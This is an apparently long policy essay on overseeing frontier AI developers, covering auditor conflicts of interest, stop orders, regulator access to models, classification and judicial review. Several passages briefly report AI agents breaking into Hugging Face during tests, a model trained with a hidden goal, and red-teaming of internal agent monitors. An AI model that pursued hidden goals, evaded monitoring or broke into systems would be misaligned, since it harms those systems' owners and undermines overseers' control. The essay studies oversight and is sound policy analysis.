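Even an honest verifier can have a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose it earns €10 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report creates a 30% chance of losing the contract, the report has an expected cost of €15 million. If a lenient report creates a 5% chance of losing a licence worth €100 million, its expected cost is €5 million. The verifier can save the €10 million difference without lying, by choosing an easier test or accepting a doubtful explanation.

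Credit-rating agencies faced this incentive before 2008, because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year, 83% eventually lost it. The agencies' models also contributed, because they underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

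An earlier change in the industry better isolates the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

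The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on private auditors in Gujarat, run by the same researchers who tested government inspections. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator.

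The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, when 59% actually did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most. Gujarat's regulator added random assignment to its rules in 2015.

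### Which remedies would work for frontier AI?

Because the researchers changed several things together, their results can't show how much each contributed. But each change deals with a different weakness. Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient checker, pooled payment stops it from rewarding a lenient checker, and repeated measurements give careless or dishonest checkers reason to fear exposure.

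**Random assignment** would be easy to organise for a few large developers, but it needs enough qualified verifiers. If only three exist and one lacks expertise in biological weapons, a lottery could assign that one to the developer whose model poses the greatest biological weapons risk. The regulator could draw lots among the verifiers qualified for each kind of test. It should also reassign verifiers every few years to limit the risk of capture.

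**Pooled payment** is easier to adopt. Developers would pay a levy, and the regulator would pay verifiers at rates fixed in advance. The FRONTIER Act includes neither remedy. It bars developers from tying payment for the yearly audits to the results. For the more important verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to rules set by the Under Secretary, and the developer still chooses whom to hire.

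**Re-checks** are harder in AI than in pollution control. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but whether a safety plan is adequate is partly a matter of opinion. Regulators could instead test verifiers by giving them a model with a known flaw to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a similar test, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the exercise suggests that a regulator could measure verifiers' skill and that verifiers need more access than customers have.

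The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Verifiers would also have to send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not request changes to the final version before officials saw it. These rules would help, but the Under Secretary's office would need its own experts to know which findings to doubt.

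The Institute for Law & AI would rather make developers buy **liability insurance** for the harm their models might cause than let them choose their verifiers. An insurer that overlooked a danger would lose its own capital, so it would have reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless developers more. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, unless a victim was killed or seriously hurt and the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct.

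Insurance suits moderate harms that happen often enough to price, such as break-ins by AI agents. It works less well for catastrophes, because insurers have no record of past AI disasters to calculate premiums from, and the losses from one disaster could exceed everything they own. The United States has required liability insurance for nuclear plants since 1957, but the law also limits the industry's total liability because private insurers would not cover an unlimited loss. Insurance also depends on victims being able to sue. Ball's proposal would reduce developers' liability, as SB 813 would have done, which would give insurers less reason to check what developers do.

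For the largest developers, the best approach is probably to assign qualified verifiers at random, pay them from a levy, and have public testers repeat some of their work. Insurance could then cover the smaller harms. Developers would lose their choice of verifier, but that choice is the main source of the conflict of interest.

### Dividing the work by function

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work before any such body exists. Different institutions, each separately funded, would specify what counts as safe, build the testing tools and evaluate the models. Companies would not pay for the specifications but would pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Sharing the tools would make different evaluators' results comparable. Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. For example, RAND, a research institute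 with experience of classified work, could be paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

Under the plan, companies would no longer define safety for themselves. Evaluators with different concerns could examine the same model, which may reveal dangers to privacy as well as to national security. To stop companies from withdrawing when they dislike a result, Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally.

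Dividing the work this way creates new problems. People who write specifications without testing models may ask for things that nobody can measure. After a disaster, each institution could blame another. A multi-year agreement binds only the companies that sign it. None of the three institutions could make an unwilling developer hand over a model or fix a flaw, so the plan still needs a public authority with legal powers.

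## Who should be able to halt an AI model?

An unwilling developer will stop only if somebody has the legal power to make it stop. A stop order is a binding order to delay, restrict, withdraw or halt the development or use of a model. No other power matters as much, both for the protection it offers and for the damage its abuse could do. A stop order can prevent irreversible harm, for instance by keeping a company from publishing the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons. It can also cut a company off from all its customers within a day.

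Export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 kept two of its models offline for 19 days, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin suspended President Trump's ban on Anthropic almost four weeks after he announced it. By then, an Anthropic executive told the court, six federal agencies had cancelled contracts or stopped using the company's technology (FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*). Users abroad can lose access too. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* relays a warning that the American restrictions on Anthropic's models show the danger of relying on an ally for critical technology.

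Legislators who create a power to halt AI models have to decide who may use it, what that person must prove, and whether a court hears the case before or after the order takes effect. They also have to decide how long an order lasts and who pays if it was wrong.

### Anthropic's draft bill

By early November 2026, Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would make stop orders rare. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the order. No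 other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Anthropic's draft bill would apply to Anthropic itself. It builds on a framework the company published in June, which covers a developer only if it trains models above a high computing threshold and has yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly research spending above $1 billion. But the bill would also protect Anthropic and its large competitors from the kind of treatment Anthropic received in 2026. If the bill's limits applied to export controls, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's approval for what it did in June. The bill would help less against the Pentagon, because a customer that refuses to buy a model isn't halting it.

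The public would gain less, because the thresholds are high. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Because the law would apply to future risk, a small incident could still count as evidence of a larger danger. But a judge would probably not halt a model over a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face.

The June framework (Anthropic, 2026) gave legislators more options. It suggested that an agency could act if a developer had not completed a required evaluation, or had not given the evaluators enough time or access. These failures are much easier to prove than that a model is dangerous. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on the agency's own assessment alone. An official who wanted to punish a company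 would therefore need a procedural failure or a finding of risk from outside the agency. In an emergency, the agency might impose a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Press accounts of the draft bill mention no such order.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the government to be able to block internal training and use of a model, as well as its release, through a defined administrative process. The article is a hostile opinion piece that suggests he is writing rules to suit his company. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas the draft bill would override some of their rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that mandatory testing will have "teeth", since the major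 developers already test their models. A stop order could make the testing requirement more effective, but only if officials are willing to use it.

The draft bill's main weakness is that if Commerce does nothing, nobody else in the federal government can go to the judge, and the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary. The bill therefore does much more to stop a president from harming a company than from sparing one. Congress could reduce this problem by letting a state attorney general, or the evaluators who found the danger, bring the same evidence to the same judge.

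The next Congress may prefer stronger powers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs of large majorities for "kill switches". Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so even if they all agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

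### Regulators that can act without a judge

The British committee that proposed a regulator would give it much broader powers. *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, recommends that the regulator be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Power over testing matters because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants companies and the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. Its summary gives no casualty threshold and no maximum length for an order, so the bill's drafters would have to supply them.

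Quick action would benefit the public most, but British testing companies would also gain. The committee hopes that AI assurance will become an export industry, and mandatory verification would give these companies customers at home.

The British government has not accepted the plan. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government had earlier rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies, and argues that such a switch needs international agreement to work. This argument is only partly right, because a British order could stop a company from serving customers in Britain, though not from running the model on American servers. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must be able to step in if AI goes wrong (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). He could mean a stop order or just an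 off switch that the developer controls.

Licensing goes further because a company needs permission before it acts. The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to hold a licence before they train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would also require licences for large data centres and for companies that build applications on a licensed model, although approval would be automatic if the application adds no significant capability. A safety board could order a shutdown even after approval. This system suits people who think delay is safer than a mistaken release, and established developers that can withstand the delay.

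OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law has the opposite default. It makes pre-release evaluation mandatory, but the government's testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The American testing office receives about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV, so it might miss many deadlines. OpenAI has since argued for rules on when AI development should slow or stop (TechRadar, *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*), which would be a considerable change from the blueprint.

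These defaults also affect how easily officials can abuse their power. Under licensing, a hostile official can block a model by leaving the application undecided and saying that his staff are still studying it. That gives a court no order to overturn, so a licensing law needs a deadline for each decision and a judge who can enforce it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the switch. His complaint applies even more to a licensing board than to a department that needs a judge's approval to halt a model.

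Legislators can limit officials' discretion by writing a general rule. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days. No official would have to single out a company to impose this pause, but Amodei would let an agency extend it, and the agency could do so for just one company.

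Even a ban on a whole class of systems would leave room for discretion. Bills in the British Parliament and the US Congress would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the British bill defines partly as a system able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Somebody would have to decide whether a particular model could do that, probably before it had done so.

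### A dangerous finding two days before release

Suppose a developer called Northlight plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, outside evaluators find that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Northlight replies that the evaluators tested a version without the filters that will screen customers' questions. Both sides may be honest, and nobody can settle the dispute before the release.

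| Design | Who acts, and when | If the finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The evaluators have until noon on Friday to tell Commerce, which can then ask a judge for an order | The judge may refuse, and Northlight loses little. If the judge grants the order, Northlight must get it lifted |
| Provisional order, as in Anthropic's June framework | The agency halts the release on Wednesday and goes to court | The order ends when the court rejects it or time runs out |
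| The British committee's plan | The regulator delays the release on Wednesday | Northlight challenges the order, which may stay in force meanwhile |
| Licensing | The licensing office withholds approval on Tuesday | The release waits until the office changes its mind or a court intervenes |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | The government's testers can warn the public but cannot block the release | Northlight releases the model on time |

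The draft bill's 72-hour reporting period would let the evaluators wait until Friday morning to report, when the model would already have been out for almost a day. Conscientious evaluators would call Commerce on Tuesday. In that case, going to a judge first need not be slow, because the ordinary federal rules allow a judge to issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

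Commerce would still have to show that the danger was near. Somebody who used the model to make a virus might need months to grow and spread it, so a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not near. But if Northlight planned to publish the weights, Thursday would be the last chance to prevent the harm. The law should therefore require judges to consider both how soon the harm would occur and whether waiting would remove the chance to prevent it.

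A law requiring evaluators to finish two weeks before release would avoid most of these emergencies. A judge could hear both sides while Northlight's engineers repeated the test with the filters on. But the law would delay every Northlight model by two weeks, including the harmless ones.

### How much proof, for how long?

The evidence needed for a stop order should depend on how long the order lasts. In the simplest case, a halt is worthwhile if

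*p* × *H* > *C* × *t*

where *p* is the probability that the finding is right, *H* is the expected harm the halt would prevent if it is, *C* is the cost of each day's delay and *t* is the number of days.

If *H* is €2 billion and each day of a halt costs Northlight and its customers €20 million, a ten-day halt costs €200 million. It is worthwhile if the finding has more than a 10% chance of being right. A 90-day halt costs €1.8 billion, so the chance would have to be above 90%. Officials could therefore halt the model for a few days on fairly weak evidence, but would need much stronger evidence to extend the halt.

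The formula leaves out two problems. An official can make almost any halt look worthwhile by claiming that *H* is enormous, since even a tiny chance of a million deaths outweighs a company's lost sales. To prevent this, the law should require evidence that others can check, such as a test result that a second team has reproduced. An official could also keep renewing a short order, which is a reason to forbid a second order without new evidence.

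Each day of a halt may also do more harm than the last. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company were mistakenly ordered to halt for six weeks, it could lose its lead even if it later won in court.

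### What aircraft groundings teach

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, much as the FAA, the American aviation regulator, does with aircraft. The FAA can ground aircraft immediately, without a hearing, and has done so often enough that there are past cases to examine.

In May 1979 an engine tore off a DC-10 during take-off from Chicago and 273 people died. The FAA grounded DC-10s for 37 days. Investigators traced the failure mainly to damage from the airline's maintenance method. In January 2013 the agency grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures in nine days, although nobody had died. The aircraft returned about three months later with a redesigned battery and a fireproof case, before investigators had established exactly what had gone wrong. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded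 171 aircraft the next day. Airlines began flying them again within three weeks, after inspecting them.

The worst mistake in this record was the FAA's failure to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. A second crash killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, and its order lasted 20 months. Foreign regulators limited the damage from the FAA's delay because they could ground the aircraft without waiting for it, which is an argument against leaving AI stop orders to a single department.

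These orders also ended when the manufacturer or the airlines met a stated condition, such as an inspection or a redesigned part. An order against Northlight should likewise specify which test the model has to pass, so that officials can't keep finding new objections.

Legislators writing AI laws could copy a safeguard on the FAA's power over certificates. A pilot or airline whose certificate the FAA suspends on emergency grounds has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. Congress added the five-day review in 2000 after complaints that the FAA declared emergencies too readily.

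Aircraft groundings are a weaker precedent for judging the risk of political abuse. The order to ground the 737 MAX affected every airline that flew it, and investigators had wreckage and flight recordings to examine. An AI stop order would name one company's model, perhaps on the basis of a disputed test, so a president would have much more opportunity to single out a critic.

The best arrangement is probably a provisional order. A regulator could halt a release for up to ten days if it showed the company its evidence at once, and the order would then end unless a judge extended it. Sunstein's emergency orders would be similar if Congress added a time limit, and so would the Commission's power under the AI Act to restrict or recall a model. The case for asking a judge first, as Anthropic proposes, is stronger in the United States, where the president can dismiss the regulator, provided that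 a judge is available at any hour. In either version, judges would sometimes misunderstand the science and let a dangerous model out, so they should have technical advisers who work for neither the company nor the regulator.

### Who pays for a mistaken order?

Anthropic's framework lists several safeguards against overreach, but they don't include compensation for a company whose model is wrongly halted. Existing law gives such a company little. In US federal courts, a private party that asks for a temporary order normally has to put up money in case the order proves wrongful, but the government does not.

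In March 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration found traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes after an anonymous threat, and kept Chilean fruit off the market for several days. Growers and importers sued over losses they put at hundreds of millions of dollars, arguing that the laboratory had been careless. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1995 because American law bars damages for officials' policy judgements, even careless ones. Claimants fare only slightly better under European law. The European Commission blocked a merger between the electrical companies Schneider and Legrand in 2001, and a court annulled the decision a year later. Schneider sought about €1.7 billion in damages and received €50,000.

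If the regulator had to compensate companies in full for mistaken orders, its officials would hesitate to halt a model even when the evidence was good, because one day of Northlight's losses would be about twice the American testing office's yearly budget. But a government that owed nothing for unjustified orders could use them to ruin a critic at little expense. A law could make the treasury, not the regulator, pay the company's direct losses when a court finds that the order lacked the required evidence or had an improper motive. The company would get nothing for honest mistakes, so the ten-day limit would be its main protection against them.

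## What may the regulator see, and how is misuse prevented?

A regulator with ten days to put good evidence before a judge needs to examine a model closely. Thieves, rival companies and other parts of its own government would also be interested in what it sees.

| What inspection can expose | Who could misuse it | How badly |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hostile states, criminals, rival developers, the inspecting government | Worst of all: a thief could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies |
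| Dangerous capability findings | Terrorists, hackers, intelligence services looking for weapons | Severe if the file explains the method, slight if it gives only a score |
| Security weaknesses | Hackers and hostile states | Severe until the developer repairs them, since they may lead to the weights |
| Trade secrets | Rivals, and officials who later work for them | Mostly financial, though they could help a hostile state catch up |
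| Users' conversations | Blackmailers, police, a government looking for critics | Grave for the people concerned, and possibly for millions of them |

Leaks have already happened without a regulator involved. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this leak as a case of accidental exposure. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, according to the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

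In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest, because an evaluator, or anyone with the evaluator's password, could strip out safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. They rated the risk of test results being accidentally exposed as high, and the risk of their being used as a weapon as low. The ratings are rough judgements about private evaluators. They probably understate the risk from a regulator, which can compel a company to hand over more and may have political motives.

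### What evaluators can establish at each level of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels.

With black-box access, evaluators send questions through an interface and read the answers. They can find dangerous capabilities, especially if the developer supplies a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, but they can't show that a capability is absent. Suppose a model gives usable weapon instructions once in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who ask 200 times have an 82% chance of never seeing them (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), while an attacker who asks 10,000 times will almost certainly get them.

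Grey-box access also gives evaluators some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. They can also train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. But a dishonest evaluator could use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

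White-box access lets evaluators trace and alter the signals anywhere inside a model, so they can look for hidden behaviour that none of their questions would trigger. In Anthropic's exercise, in which teams examined a model with a hidden goal, the only team that failed was the one without this kind of access. White-box access also gives a thief the best chance of reconstructing the model.

If developers keep model weights on their own servers, the regulator can have the same access with less risk of theft. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five models are stolen in the same year is about one in three million. If the regulator keeps copies of all five and is just as easy to rob, that chance rises to at least 5%. Regulators should therefore test models on the developers' servers.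 *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving researchers the minimum access sufficient for their work, through a controlled interface. That seems a good rule for officials too, as long as the developer doesn't decide what is sufficient.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

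*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a developer, with much the same access as its own risk staff, so that they can see how it supervises its models. In March 2026 an employee of the research group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Their findings are weaker because they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

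Evaluators on site will sometimes see secrets by chance. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out of the building. The company could redact sensitive details from the evaluators' public report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Without that control, a company could remove any embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

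### Mehta's warning about the regulator

These precautions protect a developer from careless or dishonest evaluators, but not from the government that employs them. Pranav Mehta addresses that danger in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a new government clearing house. Developers would report to it any dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control in the models they use internally.

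Mehta warns that a government could abuse such a regulator in four ways. It could use safety reports to monitor what each company's models can do, and spies could then use a warning about a model's hacking skills to identify capabilities they want. It could coerce developers into working with the intelligence services. It could order them to build backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Or it could retaliate against a company that had fallen out of favour.

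The third abuse has a recent parallel. According to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from Britain the next month. British law forbids companies from revealing that they have received such an order.

Mehta cites the reversals in American AI policy since 2025 as evidence. They show that a government's aims can change, but not that officials would abuse safety reports. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is better evidence of a motive for abuse. Mehta also suggests sending the reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is a weak point in his design. That bureau administers the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, so the office that read a company's safety reports could also restrict its products.

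### Have his remedies worked elsewhere?

Mehta proposes five safeguards, and governments have tried versions of all of them.

**Purpose limits** would make it an offence to use the reports for anything but safety. American census law has such a rule, and an official who discloses somebody's answers can go to prison for up to five years. But a frightened legislature can lift a purpose limit when people most need it, as Congress did in 1942 when it suspended the confidentiality of census records. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found in 2007 that, after the suspension, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

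**Data minimisation** means collecting no more than the task requires. It is more durable, because a later government can't misuse records that nobody collected. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it when they no longer need it. American pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Mehta would keep weights, users' data and commercial secrets out of the clearing house, but the reports he proposes would still include evidence of dangerous capabilities. An intelligence service would want that evidence most, so data minimisation does little against the first abuse on his list.

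**A mixed oversight board** would include developers and civil-society groups, and would publish how officials had used the data. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a comparable US body for counterterrorism programmes, though its members come from both parties and not from industry. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. A president would find it harder to empty seats that outside organisations fill.

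**Court review** would cover escalation decisions and the special status, with stricter duties, that Mehta wants for the most important developers. American regulators gave the insurer MetLife a similar status in 2014 because they judged that its failure could endanger the financial system. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge cancelled the designation, partly because the regulators had not considered its cost. The review restrained officials, but it also freed a very large company from closer supervision, and economists still disagree about whether that was wise.

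**Expiry dates** would end the clearing house's powers unless the legislature renewed them. This worked in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The law behind the programme was about to expire, so Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. But in July 2023 Congress let another law lapse, and federal inspectors lost their authority to check security at about 3,200 chemical facilities. An expiry date seems sensible for data-sharing powers, but if the power to inspect dangerous models had one, a few obstructive legislators could end those inspections by blocking renewal.

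Mehta concedes that his safeguards only reduce the risk. He wants them in place even while reporting is voluntary, because a hostile government could later inherit the system and make it compulsory without redesigning it.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging what evaluators do during a test, but the European Commission can make a developer switch off such logs to keep the Commission's test questions secret. A compromise would be to keep the logs sealed and let a court open them if someone suspects that an official copied a model.

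### When findings become state secrets

Some test results would be dangerous to publish, such as a method for attacking a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues observe that FINRA's examinations of stockbrokers have never produced a national security asset, while an AI evaluation body soon would. With early access to every developer's models, that body would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Civilian agencies have a poor record of protecting sensitive data. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen 21.5 million people's background-check records from its personnel office.

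Classified material also brings in the intelligence services, because they have the secure buildings and the cleared staff. This has begun in the United States, where a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and calls for limits on how officials use what they see. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA had a key role in this voluntary programme and that a senior official said it wanted access to "all" models.

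The civilian testing office, CAISI, is moving in the same direction. Its newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. These versions make the tests more informative, but they would also be more useful to a thief than the public product.

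*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government finished the details of the voluntary programme by its 1 August deadline and refused to disclose them. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit and the advocacy group Protect Democracy was criticising the programme, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* acknowledges that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but argues that the programme mainly gives the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

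That is a good reason to hide the test questions and detailed results, but not the procedure, the limits on use or the names of the agencies that see the data. If those are secret, nobody outside can check whether officials are keeping to the programme's purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding what is secret before the first classified finding, because national security labels tend to spread when nobody has defined them. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings about its own model, and only people with clearance would see details of dangerous capabilities. In Northlight's case, the public would learn that the model had failed a biological test, Northlight would learn which safeguard had failed, and the steps for making the virus would stay classified. A small group of cleared people from the intelligence services could advise on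 threats but would not write the tests.

How well the tiers work depends on who assigns findings to them. A 2009 US executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can't enforce that rule on documents they have never heard of. A judge or reviewer from outside the agency, with a security clearance, should be able to move a finding to a less restricted tier.

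### Should cloud companies report their customers?

Inspectors can visit only the developers the regulator knows about. Others might rent computers from a cloud provider and train a powerful model unnoticed. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that providers check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and report risky cases. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement.

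Supporters argue that the intrusion can be small. A cloud provider already knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can report those facts without reading the customer's data. A high threshold would also affect very few people. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days, far more than a hobbyist would rent.

Critics fear that the checks will cover more and more customers. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since then but the threshold has not changed, and in 2023 the government received more than 20 million such reports. Similarly, a fixed computing threshold would cover more customers each year as chips get cheaper. A government with a record of who rents computing power could also see which journalists, researchers and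 opposition groups were running their own AI systems.

The checks would miss some of the people they are meant to find. A developer could split its work among several providers or build its own data centre. Someone misusing a downloaded model needs only a few chips, and a threshold low enough to catch that person would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

The case for reporting very large training runs is therefore much stronger than the case for checking every customer. A law could require providers to report the customer's identity, the amount of computing power and the dates. It could also require the legislature to review the reporting threshold every two years. Officials would need a court order to see the customer's data, and any demand for users' conversations would still have to pass the proportionality test.

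## Who holds the regulator to account?

A judge who must approve a search of a customer's data can protect that customer only if she can check what officials tell her. Some other overseers can overturn a decision but know little about how officials reached it, and others can read every file but only make recommendations.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
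| Courts | The evidence in a case that somebody brings | Can cancel a decision, and sometimes replace it | Hours for an emergency order, years for a final ruling |
| Legislatures | What officials say at hearings or hand over | The law and the budget, but rarely a single case | Days for a hearing, years for a law |
| Inspectors general and auditors | Nearly all of an agency's files | Nothing directly | Months or years |
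| Expert panels | Public research and whatever the regulator shares | Nothing directly | Weeks |
| Press and whistleblowers | What insiders know | Nothing directly, though they can prompt others to act | Days, once somebody talks |

### Legality and merits

When judges review the legality of a decision, they ask whether the regulator had the power to make it, followed the required procedure, got its facts right and gave adequate reasons. If the regulator failed any of these tests, they cancel the decision and usually leave the regulator to decide again. When judges review the merits, they consider the question afresh and can replace the regulator's decision with their own.

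The EU AI Act uses both kinds of review. The European Commission states that the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on model providers. The court can cancel, reduce or increase them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In December 2025, the EU's General Court used the same power in a competition case against Intel. It upheld the Commission's finding that Intel had paid computer makers to delay or drop products containing a rival's chips, but cut the fine from €376 million to about €237 million.

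Courts review an order to withdraw a model only for legality. They would ask whether the Commission had made a clear error about the danger, not whether they would have withdrawn the model themselves. This makes sense because judges know more about punishment than about AI models. But a withdrawal may get a lighter review than a fine, even when it costs the company more than the largest fine would.

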